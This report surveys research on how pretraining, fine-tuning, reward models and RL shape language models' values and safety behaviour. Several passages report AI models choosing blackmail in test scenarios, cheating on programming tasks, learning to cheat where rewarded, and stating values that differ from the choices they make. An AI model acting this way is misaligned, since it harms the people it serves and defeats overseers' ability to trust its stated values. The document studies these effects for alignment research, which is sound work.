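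As answers to the positive prompts, agency words ranked higher with the Llama-based models than with the Gemma-based ones, and communion words ranked higher with the Gemma-based models. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing, so how often the base models use these words can't alone explain the difference. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring words for a Llama-based model, by 3.67 to 2.33 on average. For a Gemma-based model, the averages were 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

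Christian and colleagues also found differences using a second dictionary, of moral terms, but some are harder to interpret. Words about loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma-based models on prompts for both the best thing and the worst thing, which is odd if the ranking reflects a model's values.

### A reward that nobody gave

To find the source of the preference, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the same words. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pretraining showed the same split between agency and communion, so it existed before anyone trained either model to follow instructions or score answers.

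They also found a way to write the difference between two language models as a reward. If RL starts from a model π₁ and uses a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best possible policy for a reward r is

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answers the reward favors. The formula works for almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. For example, if π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

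Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 5%, while Llama answers "Love" 10% of the time and "Freedom" 40%. With β = 1, and leaving out c(x), the implicit reward is log 8 = 2.08 for "Freedom" and log(1/6) = −1.79 for "Love". A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion in Gemma to one in a billion in Llama would get log 1,000 = 6.91, more than either word, even though both models almost never write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores 0.47, "Love" scores −0.63, and the junk token scores almost zero.

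To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure ranked all ten at the top. When they applied it to the real Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

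The formula shows that a difference in pretraining can look exactly like the result of RL if one sees only the models' output probabilities, so it doesn't show that any reward produced the difference.

### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

The ten reward models came from several developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own with identical settings. They started from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained on either about 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset or 13,000 to 106,000 from another.

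With the first dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed over about the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps and then stayed roughly constant without closing. Each reward model had moved toward the other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised them for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". With the second dataset, training on more pairs left a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. The source of the data made little difference.

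Other base models may need more preference data. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the others after training on 106,000 preference pairs. Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

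Christian and colleagues describe the inherited preference as surprisingly durable. Their results for Llama and Gemma seem to support a weaker claim, that the preference lasts until enough data contradict it. Their runs also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have made the preference harder to remove than it would be with full training. The controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so these reward models may have inherited some effects of earlier post-training.

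The training rule helps to explain why so much data was necessary. If a reward model multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight, a preference pair changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − p)(f₁ − f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose a reward model starts with a weight of 2 on praise for freedom and 1 on praise for love. If both answers in a pair praise freedom equally and one is clearer, the pair changes the weight on clarity and has no direct effect on the other two. Preference data mostly compare answers to ordinary requests, so relatively few pairs will bear on freedom and love at all.

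### When reward carries another model's pretraining

A learned reward model is itself mostly a product of prediction, unlike a game score or a check on a mathematical answer, which come from outside the network. This makes the contrast between prediction and reward less clear. If a developer trains a Gemma model with a reward model built on Llama, the Gemma model may come to favor freedom. That preference would have come from Llama's pretraining, but because it appeared during RL, someone comparing checkpoints would attribute it to reward.

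This matters especially for the second view, which holds that reward determines what survives. That may be true, but where people's judgments leave a question open, the reward model relies on what it learned from text. The verifiable rewards used in RLVR mostly avoid this problem, because a program that runs tests is not pretrained.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated how language models weighed competing aims at different points in post-training. They used a theory from cognitive science that explains polite speech as a compromise between a speaker's aims. The weights shifted most early in post-training. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects on the weights than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

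### Stances set by imitation

Political opinions behave differently from the ranking of love and freedom. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four base models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

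A model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far a stance moved during a stage of training and what fraction of the stage had passed before the stance neared its highest or lowest point.

SFT changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama 3 3B was 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the same model was 15 points more likely to be supportive and hardly any more likely to be neutral. The stances in the datasets explain this difference, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. On the topics tested, 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those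 in Alpaca were supportive.

Preference training with two popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which fits most of their results, but on climate change the SimPO method raised support by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers express similar values and differ mostly in style. In the update formula above, the entries of f₁ − f₂ that concern values would then be close to zero.

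To test this explanation, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. The results for Llama 3 3B on immigration depended on the training method:

| Method | Effect of the wider gap in values |
|---|---|
| DPO | Support rose by 53 points when the data favored it; when the data favored opposition, the model moved only part of the way |
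| SimPO | Support rose by 15 points when the data favored it |
| PPO | Support changed by 0 to 2 points in either version |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training can override the values set by SFT. On immigration, this is only partly true, because even DPO did not make opposition the model's main stance. Of the three methods, only PPO trains on the model's own attempts with a separate reward. Its KL penalty probably limited how far the model shifted, since weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. The PPO result is therefore weak evidence of how much reward could change a model's values under a weaker penalty.

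*Value Drifts* emphasizes SFT and the study of reward models emphasizes pretraining, but both fit the idea that a preference inherited from an earlier stage survives until later data bear on it. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers about politics, so training on them reset the models' political stances. Ordinary preference pairs rarely bear on freedom and love, so the reward models' inherited ranking lasted much longer.

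SFT also seems to set many of Gemini's safety-related properties. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared them with the production models, which had gone through every stage of training. The two sets scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on programming tasks and several other measures. The result surprised the team, which cautioned that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

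But the answers used in SFT often come from another model, which may have learned its behavior through RL. In a follow-up, the Google DeepMind team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student often doubted that the year was 2026 and often chose blackmail in a test scenario. Both traits were much weaker when other companies' models wrote the answers. Most of the difference in blackmail came from the answers to 540 role-play prompts. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's removed the behavior, but dropping the prompts from training had almost no effect. Reward can therefore influence a model through imitation, just as prediction can influence it through a reward model.

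### Changing what models read about AI

The studies so far compare models whose pretraining differed in unknown ways. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) controlled this difference in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on unfiltered web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

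They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. The synthetic documents described situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios, and the rest came from a textbook that the documents did not draw on.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
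|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Most of the benefit didn't require pretraining from scratch. Adding 500 million tokens of these documents in the last 1% of training produced a model that, after post-training, performed within about 2 percentage points of one trained on ten times as many of these tokens throughout.

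The tests were multiple-choice questions and the models were small. Each condition had one training run, and post-training included no RL. The documents also closely resembled the tests, even for the textbook scenarios. When Tice and colleagues used fiction about admirable AI characters in less dramatic situations, the improvement was much smaller.

After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI behaved better than the unfiltered model. This fits poorly with the idea that models simply copy the AI characters in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to more bad behavior early in training makes that behavior easier for later training to target. In this report's terms, the documents may have given the model a clearer concept of misbehavior, and post-training then taught it to avoid such behavior.

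OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) supports this reading. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then gave it SFT and RLVR on math, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the version trained on documents about good behavior still did best and the version trained on documents about bad behavior did worst, though the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary conversation, these two versions did about equally well, and at least as well as a version trained on neither set. On average, all three performed about the same when acting as agents. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model. If so, the documents helped form a concept of alignment, and whether they showed good or bad behavior mattered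 less.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report stronger effects from experiments at Anthropic. They trained base models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate in a simulated scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the documents' benefit persisted through RL, and behavior continued to improve.

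The kind of RL may account for much of the difference. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's RL rewarded correct answers. The companies' documents and tests also differed, so neither result shows in general whether the influence of pretraining data survives RL.

### Stated values and chosen actions

In the Anthropic experiments, models that knew more about the company's principles blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalized the principles instead of only memorizing them. But more training on the documents could have increased the models' knowledge and reduced blackmail without one causing the other.

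Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, changed a model's behavior while its stated values stayed the same. Their models assign ships' crews to trading runs in an invented world. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that gives work to qualified crews who have had less of it. Others were trained on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Both groups then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

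When the charter later called for a crew other than the cheapest, each version of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) acted as its documents had described. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples fit both rules, and the documents determined which one each model followed, much as Turner hoped an existing diamond concept would.

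Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Yet the two versions of the charter model were about equally likely to recite the charter and to say they preferred following rules to making a profit, so a developer who only asked them about their values would not have noticed the difference.

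The contrast between 164 examples and 190 million tokens of documents is less extreme than it looks. The 164 were the only examples of the task that distinguished the two motives, and they all supported the same one. Real post-training data probably contain a lot of similarly one-sided evidence, because nobody checks every example against every value that a model is supposed to have.

In a different model, replacing SFT with RL on the same kind of ambiguous task also weakened the documents' effect. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model with SFT, but by only 8 with RL and no written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The concept was active, but the choice did not depend on it. Baines and colleagues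 couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Most of these experiments used one training run per condition, and the invented world is simple. A model could also choose the charter crew 90% of the time without having the charter as a goal, since it might not go out of its way to make sure others follow it. Still, choices are better evidence about goals than stances are, and here the two didn't match.

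### Choosing where to intervene

Shaping pretraining data helps developers most when later training will leave some behavior unspecified. Kutasov and colleagues think earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail because their safety training consisted mostly of conversations, so when they acted as agents they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters. Adding documents late in training takes fairly few resources, but it doesn't replace examples. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, GLM-4.5-Air was trained on documents about seven rules and then on examples of only five. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without documents about them. Much of that gain disappeared when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

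Demonstrations can quickly change the stances a model expresses, including in ways developers never intended. Developers therefore have reason to check what a dataset implies about values, even when it is meant to teach something else. The Gemini results suggest that if a bad trait comes from the teacher model, using a different teacher for the relevant prompts will work better than deleting examples. The reasons given in a demonstration also matter. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI turns down an unethical shortcut, which lowered the rate of misaligned actions in similar scenarios from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning lowered it to 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma, also lowered it to 3%.

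Reward is the most direct way to change a model's behavior, and no earlier training makes a badly designed reward safe. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. A well-chosen reward, however, can have broad benefits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that RL on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behavior across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the scenarios didn't cover, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure.

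Whichever stage they choose, developers need cases that distinguish the value they want from its likely substitutes. For a learned reward, they could find some by training two reward models on the same preference pairs, one built on Llama and one on Gemma. Where the two consistently disagree, the pairs probably don't determine which response should score higher, and each model's scores reflect its pretraining.
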